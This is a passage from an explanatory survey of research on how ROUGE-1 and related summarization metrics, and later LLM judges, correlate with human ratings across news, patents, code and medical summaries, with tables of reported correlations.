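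ROUGE-1 didn't always have the highest correlation with human ratings among the ROUGE scores. On the 2001 summaries of single articles, its correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for ROUGE-2. On the 10-word summaries, ROUGE-1 had 0.96 and ROUGE-2 had 0.75. The correlation also varied with summary length. For summaries of several articles, scored against all the available references, ROUGE-1 had correlations of 0.49 and 0.44 at 50 words and 0.81 and 0.84 at 200 words.

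In *Looking for a Few Good Metrics*, Lin measured how the number of articles affects the correlation with human ratings. For each sample size, he drew 1,000 random samples from the 2001 summaries of single articles and calculated the correlation for each, with stemming on and stop words removed.

| Articles in the sample | 1 | 11 | 31 | 51 | 86 | 136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

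With a single article, ROUGE-1 gave almost no information about which system the assessors preferred overall. Lin calculated that, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, about 86 articles were needed for a significant correlation with the assessors' ratings when each article had one reference summary, and about 71 when it had three. Even with 136 articles, the 95% interval for the correlation was 0.28 wide.

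These results support a fairly narrow claim. The assessors judged how much of one reference a summary covered, even though other references were available. This is a form of recall, and ROUGE-1 recall measures nearly the same thing with words instead of ideas. The coverage scores didn't measure whether a summary was readable or agreed with the article. Each task had at most 18 systems. DUC also fixed the length of the summaries, so Lin's correlations don't show that ROUGE-1 can compare summaries of very different lengths.

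### Other kinds of quality

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, argued that using coverage as the human standard favors recall. She pointed out that reversing the order of a summary's sentences would not change its coverage. For the DUC 2004 summaries, she instead used as the human standard the average of the coverage score and the assessors' ratings of linguistic quality on seven questions.

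Graham then calculated the system-level correlation between this combined rating and each of the 192 versions of ROUGE. The versions combine eight ways of counting matches with the options to turn stemming on or off, keep or remove stop words, report precision, recall or F1, and summarize a system's scores by their mean or median. The correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.79. The table shows those for the mean ROUGE-1 score without stemming.

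| ROUGE-1 | Stop words kept | Stop words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.470 | 0.604 |
| F1 | 0.637 | 0.656 |
| Precision | 0.720 | 0.704 |

Precision agreed with human ratings much better than recall, the standard choice at the time. Precision and recall rank systems almost identically when all summaries have the same number of words, so the gap suggests that word counts differed despite DUC 2004's byte limit.

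The best version of ROUGE was ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and without stop words, which had a correlation of 0.786 with human ratings. BLEU, the translation metric that Lin and Hovy had adapted for summaries, was slightly higher at 0.797, but the difference wasn't significant. Graham used Williams' test, which accounts for how closely two metrics agree when they score the same summaries. When they agree closely, even a small difference in their correlations with human ratings can be significant. For example, BLEU's lead of 0.067 over one version of ROUGE-3 was significant, but its larger lead of 0.141 over one version of ROUGE-L was not.

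Which version of ROUGE agreed best with human ratings depended on what people rated. ROUGE-2 recall without stop words had a correlation of 0.912 with ratings of coverage alone, compared with 0.878 for the best precision version. For ratings of linguistic quality alone, the correlations were 0.578 for recall and 0.660 for precision.

The choice of version also changed how systems ranked. Graham used the best version of ROUGE to rescore the twelve systems that Hong and colleagues had collected. The system ranked fourth by median ROUGE-2 recall moved to first, and the one ranked second fell to seventh.

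For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected 16 neural systems' summaries of 100 randomly chosen CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Three experts gave each summary separate ratings from 1 to 5 for coherence (whether it forms a connected whole), consistency (whether its facts agree with the article), fluency (whether its individual sentences are well written) and relevance (whether it contains the important content).

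The table shows the system-level agreement with these ratings in Kendall's tau, using eleven references per article.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
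| Summary length alone | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Share of word pairs not in the article | 0.03 | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.10 |

ROUGE-1 agreed moderately with relevance, the rating closest to DUC's coverage. A tau of 0.41 means that ROUGE-1 ordered about 71% of system pairs the same way the experts did. Its low agreement with coherence is unsurprising because it ignores word order.

The relatively high figure for consistency is odd, because ROUGE-1 doesn't check facts. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that most of the systems copied heavily from the articles. The last row supports this, since systems that wrote more new word pairs got lower ratings for consistency. Copied sentences rarely contain errors and often share words with the references. If that explains the figure, ROUGE-1 would predict consistency only while the accurate systems are the ones that copy.

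The study also shows that ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Five paid workers from Mechanical Turk rated the same summaries, and the correlation between their average ratings and the experts' was close to zero. The experts agreed poorly with each other at first (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they reviewed their largest differences and could see each other's scores.

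The reference summaries in this data were not especially good. The experts gave these published highlights an average of 3.77 for relevance, while summaries that copied the article's first three sentences averaged 4.14. One set of highlights ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news, and a system can lose ROUGE-1 points for leaving out text like this.

### Good summaries are harder to rank

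Most human ratings before 2020 came from DUC and TAC, whose systems were mostly worse than later neural networks. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) found that metrics that behave similarly on these older summaries disagree strongly about high-scoring ones. Researchers couldn't tell which metric to trust without human ratings of good summaries, so Peyrard called for collecting such ratings.

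Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiments and found that the metrics disagree about summaries in any narrow range of scores, high or low. They suggest that summaries with similar scores resemble each other, so they are hard to rank. In the rough model above, the correlation also falls as the systems' quality becomes more similar. Good summaries may therefore not be a special problem for ROUGE, but researchers who compare the best systems of the day are always working in a narrow range.

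The same team also collected new ratings for *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020), using the outputs of 25 neural systems on 100 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Eleven of the systems were *extractive*, meaning they copy sentences from the article, and 14 were *abstractive*, meaning they write their own. The researchers broke each reference into about ten short facts, such as "Bayern Munich won 6 - 1". For each summary, four paid workers marked which of these facts it contained. Like DUC's coverage score, this measures recall, so the researchers used the recall version of each metric where one existed.

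They compared the results with those for the TAC data from 2008 and 2009, and the best metric changed with the data.

| Question | TAC summaries | Newer CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Which metric ranks all systems best? | MoverScore and JS-2 | ROUGE-2 for abstractive systems and for all systems together, no clear winner for extractive ones |
| Which metric best detects a real difference between two systems? | MoverScore and JS-2 | ROUGE-2 for abstractive systems, ROUGE-1 for extractive ones |
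| Which metric ranks summaries of one article best? | MoverScore and JS-2 | The ROUGE scores |

MoverScore compares word meanings with neural networks, and JS-2 compares how often each word pair occurs in the two texts. Both ranked the newer extractive systems poorly, with correlations to human ratings of about 0.1 or less.

For each pair of systems, Bhandari and colleagues used bootstrapping to decide whether the human scores showed, with 95% confidence, that one system was better. They then made the same decision from each metric's scores and checked how often the two decisions matched. This test is closer to how researchers use ROUGE than a correlation over 25 systems is.

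Limiting the comparison to the best systems usually lowered the correlations with human ratings. For extractive and abstractive systems together, some correlations fell below zero as the group got smaller. But for extractive systems alone, ROUGE-1 correlated better with human ratings when only the top systems remained. The groups were too small for significance tests, so this exception may be due to chance.

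Earlier studies had found that metrics are better at ranking systems than at ranking summaries of one article, which fits the low share of good summaries that Böhm and colleagues found among those selected by ROUGE. For the extractive systems, the reverse was true of most metrics. MoverScore, for example, had a Pearson correlation of 0.05 at the system level and 0.74 at the summary level. This is likely because the systems were similar on average, although their summaries of any one article could be very different. Such a metric could help choose the best of several summaries, but it would be useless for choosing a system.

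### How certain the correlations are

Most of these studies have only 10 to 25 systems, so the correlations are uncertain. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It considers three methods, which resample the articles, the systems, or both.

To choose between the two methods, the researchers split the systems and articles into halves, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked how often it contained the correlation in the other. At the system level, intervals from redrawing only the articles contained it 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the data. Intervals from redrawing both systems and articles contained it 82% to 98% of the time, much closer to the intended 95%. Intervals that treat the list of systems as fixed are therefore too narrow for predicting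 how a metric will do on new systems.

With the better method, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level tau on the SummEval data ran from −0.09 to 0.84. This means ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from about one in ten to more than half of system pairs in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely, and cite an earlier estimate of about 37% of pairs for the best TAC systems. On the TAC 2008 data, with 58 systems, the interval was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

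In a simulation with the SummEval ratings, ROUGE-1 had Pearson correlations of about 0.6 at the system level and 0.3 at the summary level. Only BERTScore and QAEval were significantly better than ROUGE in several comparisons, and no other metric consistently beat all versions of ROUGE. The weak evidence for ROUGE was therefore not a reason to prefer most other metrics.

### Half a point of ROUGE-1

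Researchers rarely use ROUGE to tell a very good system from a very bad one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent summarization papers and found that new systems scored an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points higher than earlier ones on the CNN and *Daily Mail* data. The average gap between the top five models in Grusky's comparison was also 0.5 points.

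They then calculated tau using only pairs of systems whose scores were at most 0.5 points apart.

| Pairs of systems | SummEval ratings | Bhandari and colleagues' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| At most 0.5 ROUGE-1 points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

ROUGE-1 ranked these close pairs no better, or barely better, than a coin toss would. Most of its agreement with people came from pairs 5 to 10 points apart, which are easy to rank. BERTScore had a milder form of the same weakness. On the SummEval ratings, its tau fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

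The figures for close pairs are based on little data. The 16 SummEval systems form 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those pairs have systems within half a point of each other, so a tau of 0.08 means roughly 13 pairs in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. The human ratings may also be too noisy to show which of two similar systems is better. When Deutsch and colleagues used the human ratings to rank the systems on random sets of the rated articles, the rankings from two sets had a tau of at most about 0.85 with each other.

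ROUGE's own sampling noise is easier to remove. Studies usually calculate the correlation from ROUGE scores on the 100 or so articles that people rated, while papers report ROUGE on the full test set, which has 11,490 articles for CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Using the full set for ROUGE reduced the variance of the systems' scores by about 99%, and their ranking hardly changed from one sample to another. It also narrowed the confidence intervals for the correlations by an average of 51% on the SummEval data and 16% on Bhandari and colleagues' data. More test articles make it clearer which system has the higher ROUGE-1, but not whether people would prefer that system's summaries.

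### When ROUGE-1 agreed with raters

ROUGE-1 agreed well with human ratings when researchers averaged it over many texts, the systems clearly differed in quality, their summaries had similar lengths, and the raters judged how much of the reference's content a summary covered. DUC met most of these conditions by design, and its correlations dropped when raters had judged few summaries. Researchers in neural summarization kept the large test sets but stopped fixing summary length, and they used ROUGE-1 to distinguish systems whose scores differed by half a point.

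All the ratings above are for news, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of text. *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (Cohan and Goharian, 2016) found that ROUGE wasn't very reliable for summaries of scientific papers. In the same paper, a different metric, which compares the relevance of the content in the generated and reference summaries, had consistently high correlations with manual scores.

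ROUGE-1 could still track progress over several years. Deutsch and colleagues compare a run of small reported improvements to the steps of an optimizer, where some steps go the wrong way but the average direction is right. A single half-point gain is weak evidence of a better system, but a five-point gain over many papers probably reflects real progress, unless the newer systems got it by writing longer summaries.

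## Agreement with human ratings for language model outputs

Most of the neural systems in the previous section learned to summarize from the same kind of references that ROUGE later compared them with. A network trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* highlights picks up their length, choice of facts and clipped style, which raises its ROUGE-1. Large language models such as GPT-3 can summarize without that training. When a researcher asks for a three-sentence summary, the model writes one in whatever style it learned elsewhere. If people prefer that summary to the reference, similarity to the reference no longer measures quality.

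### GPT-3 against trained summarizers

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three models' summaries of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022. BRIO was a leading summarizer trained on reference summaries, and T0 had been trained on many tasks, including summarization. GPT-3 got only an instruction to summarize each CNN article in three sentences or each BBC article in one. For each article, three people read all the summaries and picked the best and the worst, based on what they would like to see when browsing the web.

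The ROUGE scores below come from 500 older articles in each standard test set, so they don't cover the articles that people judged. XSum is a data set of BBC articles with one-sentence reference summaries.

| Model | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-1 | BBC: best | BBC: worst | XSum: ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 38.49 | 20% | 56% | 49.66 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 35.06 | 30% | 29% | 44.20 |
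| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 31.86 | 57% | 15% | 28.78 |

People ranked GPT-3 first on both sources, but it had the lowest ROUGE-1 scores, by as much as 21 points. Researchers had considered differences of five points or more reliable, and such differences probably were reliable among systems trained on the same references.

Length explains little of the XSum gap. GPT-3's one-sentence summaries averaged 28 words and the references averaged 23, so a 28-word summary could score up to 0.91 on ROUGE-1. GPT-3 scored lower mainly because its summaries used different words and facts from the references.

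The references were part of the problem. XSum uses the first sentence of each BBC article as the reference and deletes it from the article, so the reference can contain facts missing from the remaining text. A model trained on these pairs learns to add unsupported details. BRIO had the highest ROUGE-1 on XSum, but people most often chose it as the worst on the BBC articles, often citing misleading or incorrect information.

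T0's scores show how much a model's ROUGE-1 gains from training on the references. Its training included three of the four data sets that Goyal and colleagues scored, and on those its ROUGE-1 was 3 to 15 points above GPT-3's. On the fourth, Newsroom, it was almost two points below.

Human judges clearly preferred GPT-3 overall, but all three agreed on it for less than 30% of the articles. *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024) found that about 50 articles are enough for a preference between news summarizers to emerge in both human and automatic evaluations, so testing more articles wouldn't have helped ROUGE.

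BERTScore made the same mistake as ROUGE-1. It gave GPT-3 0.869 on XSum, compared with 0.901 for BRIO.

### When the reference is the weaker summary

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested ten language models and two trained summarizers on 100 articles from each of two data sets. Three paid workers judged whether each summary, including the references, was faithful to its article and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. The version of GPT-3 they tested had been trained to follow instructions and saw no example summaries.

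| Summaries | CNN/*Daily Mail*: faithful | CNN/*Daily Mail*: relevance | XSum: faithful | XSum: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 3.89 |
| PEGASUS | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| References | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |

Human raters judged only 37% of the XSum reference summaries faithful to the article. A system that reproduced those references exactly would get a perfect ROUGE-1 score, but only 37% of its summaries would be judged faithful.

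Zhang and colleagues then compared the ratings with ROUGE-L and found that agreement depended on how good the references were on the quality being rated. Kendall's tau was 0.72 for relevance on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. On XSum it was 0.71 for coherence, where the references had a fairly high rating of 4.13, but 0.30 for relevance and −0.27 for faithfulness.

ROUGE-L was still somewhat useful on the CNN and *Daily Mail* data. Its main error was scoring the trained summarizers above the language models. Among the language models alone, a lead of more than 5 points usually corresponded to better human ratings.

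To test whether better references would help, six freelance writers summarized 50 articles from each data set in about 50 words. GPT-3 exceeded any word limit, so the prompt specified 25 words to get 50. Workers rated the writers' and GPT-3's summaries about equally, and in a direct comparison people preferred each about half the time.

GPT-3 copied more from the article than the freelance writers did. About 92% of its words came from the article, compared with 81% of theirs, and its copied passages averaged 12 words, compared with two. Its low ROUGE scores therefore reflect differences from the reference rather than from the article. With the freelancers' summaries as references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum went from negative to clearly positive.

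Human writers are slow and expensive, so Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, tried references written by language models. They recalculated agreement with relevance ratings from earlier studies, including SummEval.

| Metric and ratings | Original references | Written by Qwen1.5-72B | Written by Llama2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, CNN/*Daily Mail* | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
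| ROUGE-L, XSum | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L, SummEval | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L, average | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| BERTScore, average | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The new references improved agreement with human ratings most on XSum, which had the worst original references. ROUGE-L's agreement with coherence ratings hardly changed, averaging 0.41 with the old references and 0.43 or 0.37 with the new ones. BERTScore gained more than ROUGE-L, so poor references explain much of BERTScore's weak record.

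A system may also score unfairly well if it writes like the model that wrote the references. Xu and colleagues average over two reference models to reduce this effect, but the two models may share habits that people don't have. Other genres can be harder for these metrics than news, since *References Matter* found little or no correlation between the usual metrics and ratings of language model summaries across several genres.

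### Seven data sets, and a different kind of ROUGE

The broadest recent test is *LLM-ReSum*, which compared 14 metrics with human ratings of more than 1,500 summaries in seven data sets. The table gives Kendall's tau for ROUGE-1 and for a majority vote of three LLM judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters each.

| Summaries of | Rated quality | ROUGE-1 | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (SummEval) | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.84 |
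| News (SummEval) | Relevance | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| News (SummEval) | Coherence | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| News (SummEval) | Fluency | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| News (CNN/*Daily Mail*, one system) | Accuracy | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| News (XSum, one system) | Accuracy | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Reddit posts | Accuracy | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Reddit posts | Coverage | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Reddit posts | Coherence | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Scientific papers | Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.40 |
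| Scientific papers | Relevance | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Government reports | Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Government reports | Relevance | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Patents | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Patents | Coverage | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Patents | Clarity | 0.60 | 0.95 |

ROUGE-1 agreed moderately with accuracy ratings on SummEval, weakly on most other data, and well on patents. *LLM-ReSum* concludes that word overlap fails for summaries written by language models. Its data only weakly support that conclusion, because most of the summaries come from older systems, including all those in SummEval.

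The rows also contain different kinds of correlation. Two of the news data sets contain summaries by a single system, so their correlations must be over individual summaries, which are much harder to rank than systems. The Reddit correlations are probably also over individual summaries, since a tau as small as 0.08 was highly significant.

In *LLM-ReSum*, ROUGE-1 appears to have compared the summaries with the source document. The paper describes its evaluation as reference-free, and its patent data have no human-written summaries.

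*A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by much of the same team, gives stronger evidence. It scored summaries of 1,630 patents, and the XLNet system averaged 0.5298 on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L. The two scores can be equal only if practically all the shared words occur in the same order in both texts. This is very unlikely for two separately written summaries but normal when a system copies sentences from the text it is compared with, as XLNet did. GPT-3.5 rewrote more, and its ROUGE-L was about two points lower than its ROUGE-1.

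When a summary is scored against its source, one that only copies words from the source gets the highest F1 possible for the two lengths, so its score depends only on length. Copying any 100 words from a 1,000-word document gives 0.18, and copying any 300 gives 0.46, whether or not they are the important ones. This is the clearest case in which ROUGE-1 F1 rewards verbose output, because summaries are nearly always much shorter than their sources and the score keeps rising until the whole text is copied.

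The SummEval rows may also be explained by a comparison with the source instead of with references. The accuracy figure is close to the one Fabbri and colleagues found with references, but the relevance figure is only half as high. Copied text is usually accurate, but it is relevant only if the system copied the right parts.

### The patent result

*LLM-ReSum* attributes the high agreement on patents to their precise terminology, which a good summary has to keep. But its correlations are the same as those in the earlier study by Nguyen and colleagues, which cover only five systems and aren't statistically significant. Five systems form ten pairs, and a tau of 0.80 means that nine of those pairs are in the same order as in the human ratings.

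Master's students in computing and engineering rated summaries of 30 patents from 1 to 5. The last column is from GPT-4, which got the same instructions.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Accuracy (people) | Overall quality (people) | Overall quality (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 0.523 | 2.88 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.431 | 4.35 | 4.45 | 3.97 |
| BART | 0.366 | 2.78 | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| LongT5 | 0.297 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
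| HUPD-T5 | 0.233 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 2.00 |

ROUGE-1 ordered every pair of systems the same way as the human accuracy ratings, except the top two. It ranked XLNet, which copied long passages, above GPT-3.5, which people rated almost two points higher for overall quality. So despite the tau of 0.80, a researcher who used ROUGE-1 to choose the best system would have wrongly chosen XLNet.

The terminology argument could still hold for ROUGE-1 against a good reference, but it can't be tested with these data. In *PatentScore*, Yoo, Xu and Cao take the opposite view of patent claims. They argue that conventional metrics work for generic documents but miss the structural and legal features that matter in a claim.

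### Code and medicine

Programmers use language models to write short descriptions of what a piece of code does. In *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization*, Farjana, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) review 29 studies and warn that most score these descriptions with word overlap metrics, which may miss whether a description has the right meaning.

The review also describes a common technique that could raise overlap without improving the content. Researchers put existing descriptions of similar code into the prompt, and the model imitates their structure and wording. In one of the reviewed studies, choosing and ordering these examples well raised BLEU by about 10% or more. Part of such a gain may come from matching style, as with T0's advantage on the data sets it had trained on. But a consistent style can be useful in software, so a higher overlap score isn't necessarily misleading.

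In medicine, human references can still be the best summaries available. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists rated summaries by a clinical expert, Anthropic's Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Rated quality | Expert | Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 0.947 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 0.130 |
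| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 1.0 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 0.057 |

The expert's summaries came first in 26 of 50 rankings. None of the differences from Sonnet was statistically significant, but the study was small, and a gap of 0.8 points in usefulness could well be real. Raters most often marked down Llama 3.1 for unnecessary and repeated information.

Unlike in XSum, specialists wrote these references with care, so a summary that resembles them is likely to be good. A low ROUGE-1 score would still be hard to interpret, because Sonnet's summaries were nearly as good as the expert's and may have used quite different words.

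### Language models as judges

LLM judges, the usual replacement for ROUGE, can rate a summary against the article without a reference. In the table from *LLM-ReSum*, the three judges together agreed with people better than ROUGE-1 did in 14 of 16 rows. The advantage was largest for news, where ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with coherence ratings and the judges had a tau of 0.57. Since ROUGE-1 probably compared summaries with the source document there, this doesn't show how the judges would compare with ROUGE-1 if it used good references.

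In the patent study, GPT-4 and the human raters both ranked GPT-3.5 first, and their rankings differed only in the order of the bottom two systems. GPT-4 may have favored a familiar style, since both models are from OpenAI, but the human raters preferred GPT-3.5 by an even larger margin.

The judges did worst on long documents. Their agreement with human ratings of relevance was zero for government reports, compared with 0.39 for ROUGE-1. For the accuracy of summaries of scientific papers, their agreement was 0.40, compared with 0.70 for SummaC, a metric that checks whether the source supports each sentence of the summary.

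*LLM-ReSum* gives the average length of these reports and papers as about 27,000 words, but its figures are probably character counts. It lists SummEval's summaries at 343 words, several times their real length, and the patents at 9,754 words, although most have between 750 and 2,500. The texts the judges struggled with were therefore perhaps 4,500 words long. The judges were small models, and stronger ones may do better.

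*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that compared LLM judges with experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. They were lowest for open-ended counseling and highest for tasks such as clinical summaries and scoring clinical skills. These correlations measure only how well the judges ordered the texts. A judge that scores every text two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts. That error is harmless when comparing systems, but not when deciding whether a summary is safe to use.

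Judges are also more accurate than a ROUGE threshold on short answers, as the section on correctness labels showed. But results vary widely, so researchers have to check a judge on their own kind of text. *CliCARE* (2025), which uses cancer patients' records to support treatment decisions, compared its judge's ratings with those of three oncologists on a sample.

### Length and overlap bias in judges

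Clipped F1 eventually penalizes a text for being too long, but an LLM judge has no built-in length penalty. Several studies have found that LLM judges prefer longer answers. *CliCARE* found the same preference in its own setting, along with a preference based on the order of the texts and a preference for the judge's own writing.

Some of the preference for length may match what readers want. *DecipherPref* (2023) found that people also favor longer news summaries, probably because they give more details, although the pattern was less clear for Reddit posts. Removing all effect of length from a judge's scores could therefore lower their agreement with human ratings, as happened when Guo and Vosoughi corrected ROUGE-1 for length. Neither a word count nor a correlation with length can distinguish useful detail from padding.

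Language models used as judges also tend to favor machine-written text. *Blind to the Human Touch* reports more than 94,000 choices by nine models, each with about 1 to 12 billion parameters, between a human summary and a machine summary of the same text. The texts were CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and how-to guides. The prompt asked for machine summaries of about 100 words, to match the length of the human ones. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times.

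The researchers then sorted the pairs by how many words and phrases the machine summary shared with the human one, measured by the average of two ROUGE and two BLEU scores. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest judge chose the machine summary more often as overlap fell, even when a model with 1 billion parameters had written it. As overlap rose, more choices changed with the order of the texts, and these counted as ties. One judge, Mistral, chose the machine summary less than 25% of the time once the average score passed 0.5.

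ROUGE-1 and an LLM judge tend to disagree most about texts that share few words with the reference, because ROUGE-1 by definition gives these texts low scores, while the judge is especially likely to rate them above the reference. Agreement between the two on such texts would be informative because they have opposite biases.

The judges were not necessarily wrong. The pattern arises partly because two nearly identical summaries give a judge little to choose between, and many of the high-overlap texts were rewordings of the human summary, made to fill that end of the scale. Zhang and colleagues also found that people rated references like those from the *Daily Mail* and CNN below the summaries from most systems, so the judges may sometimes have been right to prefer the machine summary. Their preference for summaries by a 1-billion-parameter model is harder to explain by quality, and suggests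 that judges respond to a style that language models share. Human ratings of the same pairs would show how much of the preference is bias.
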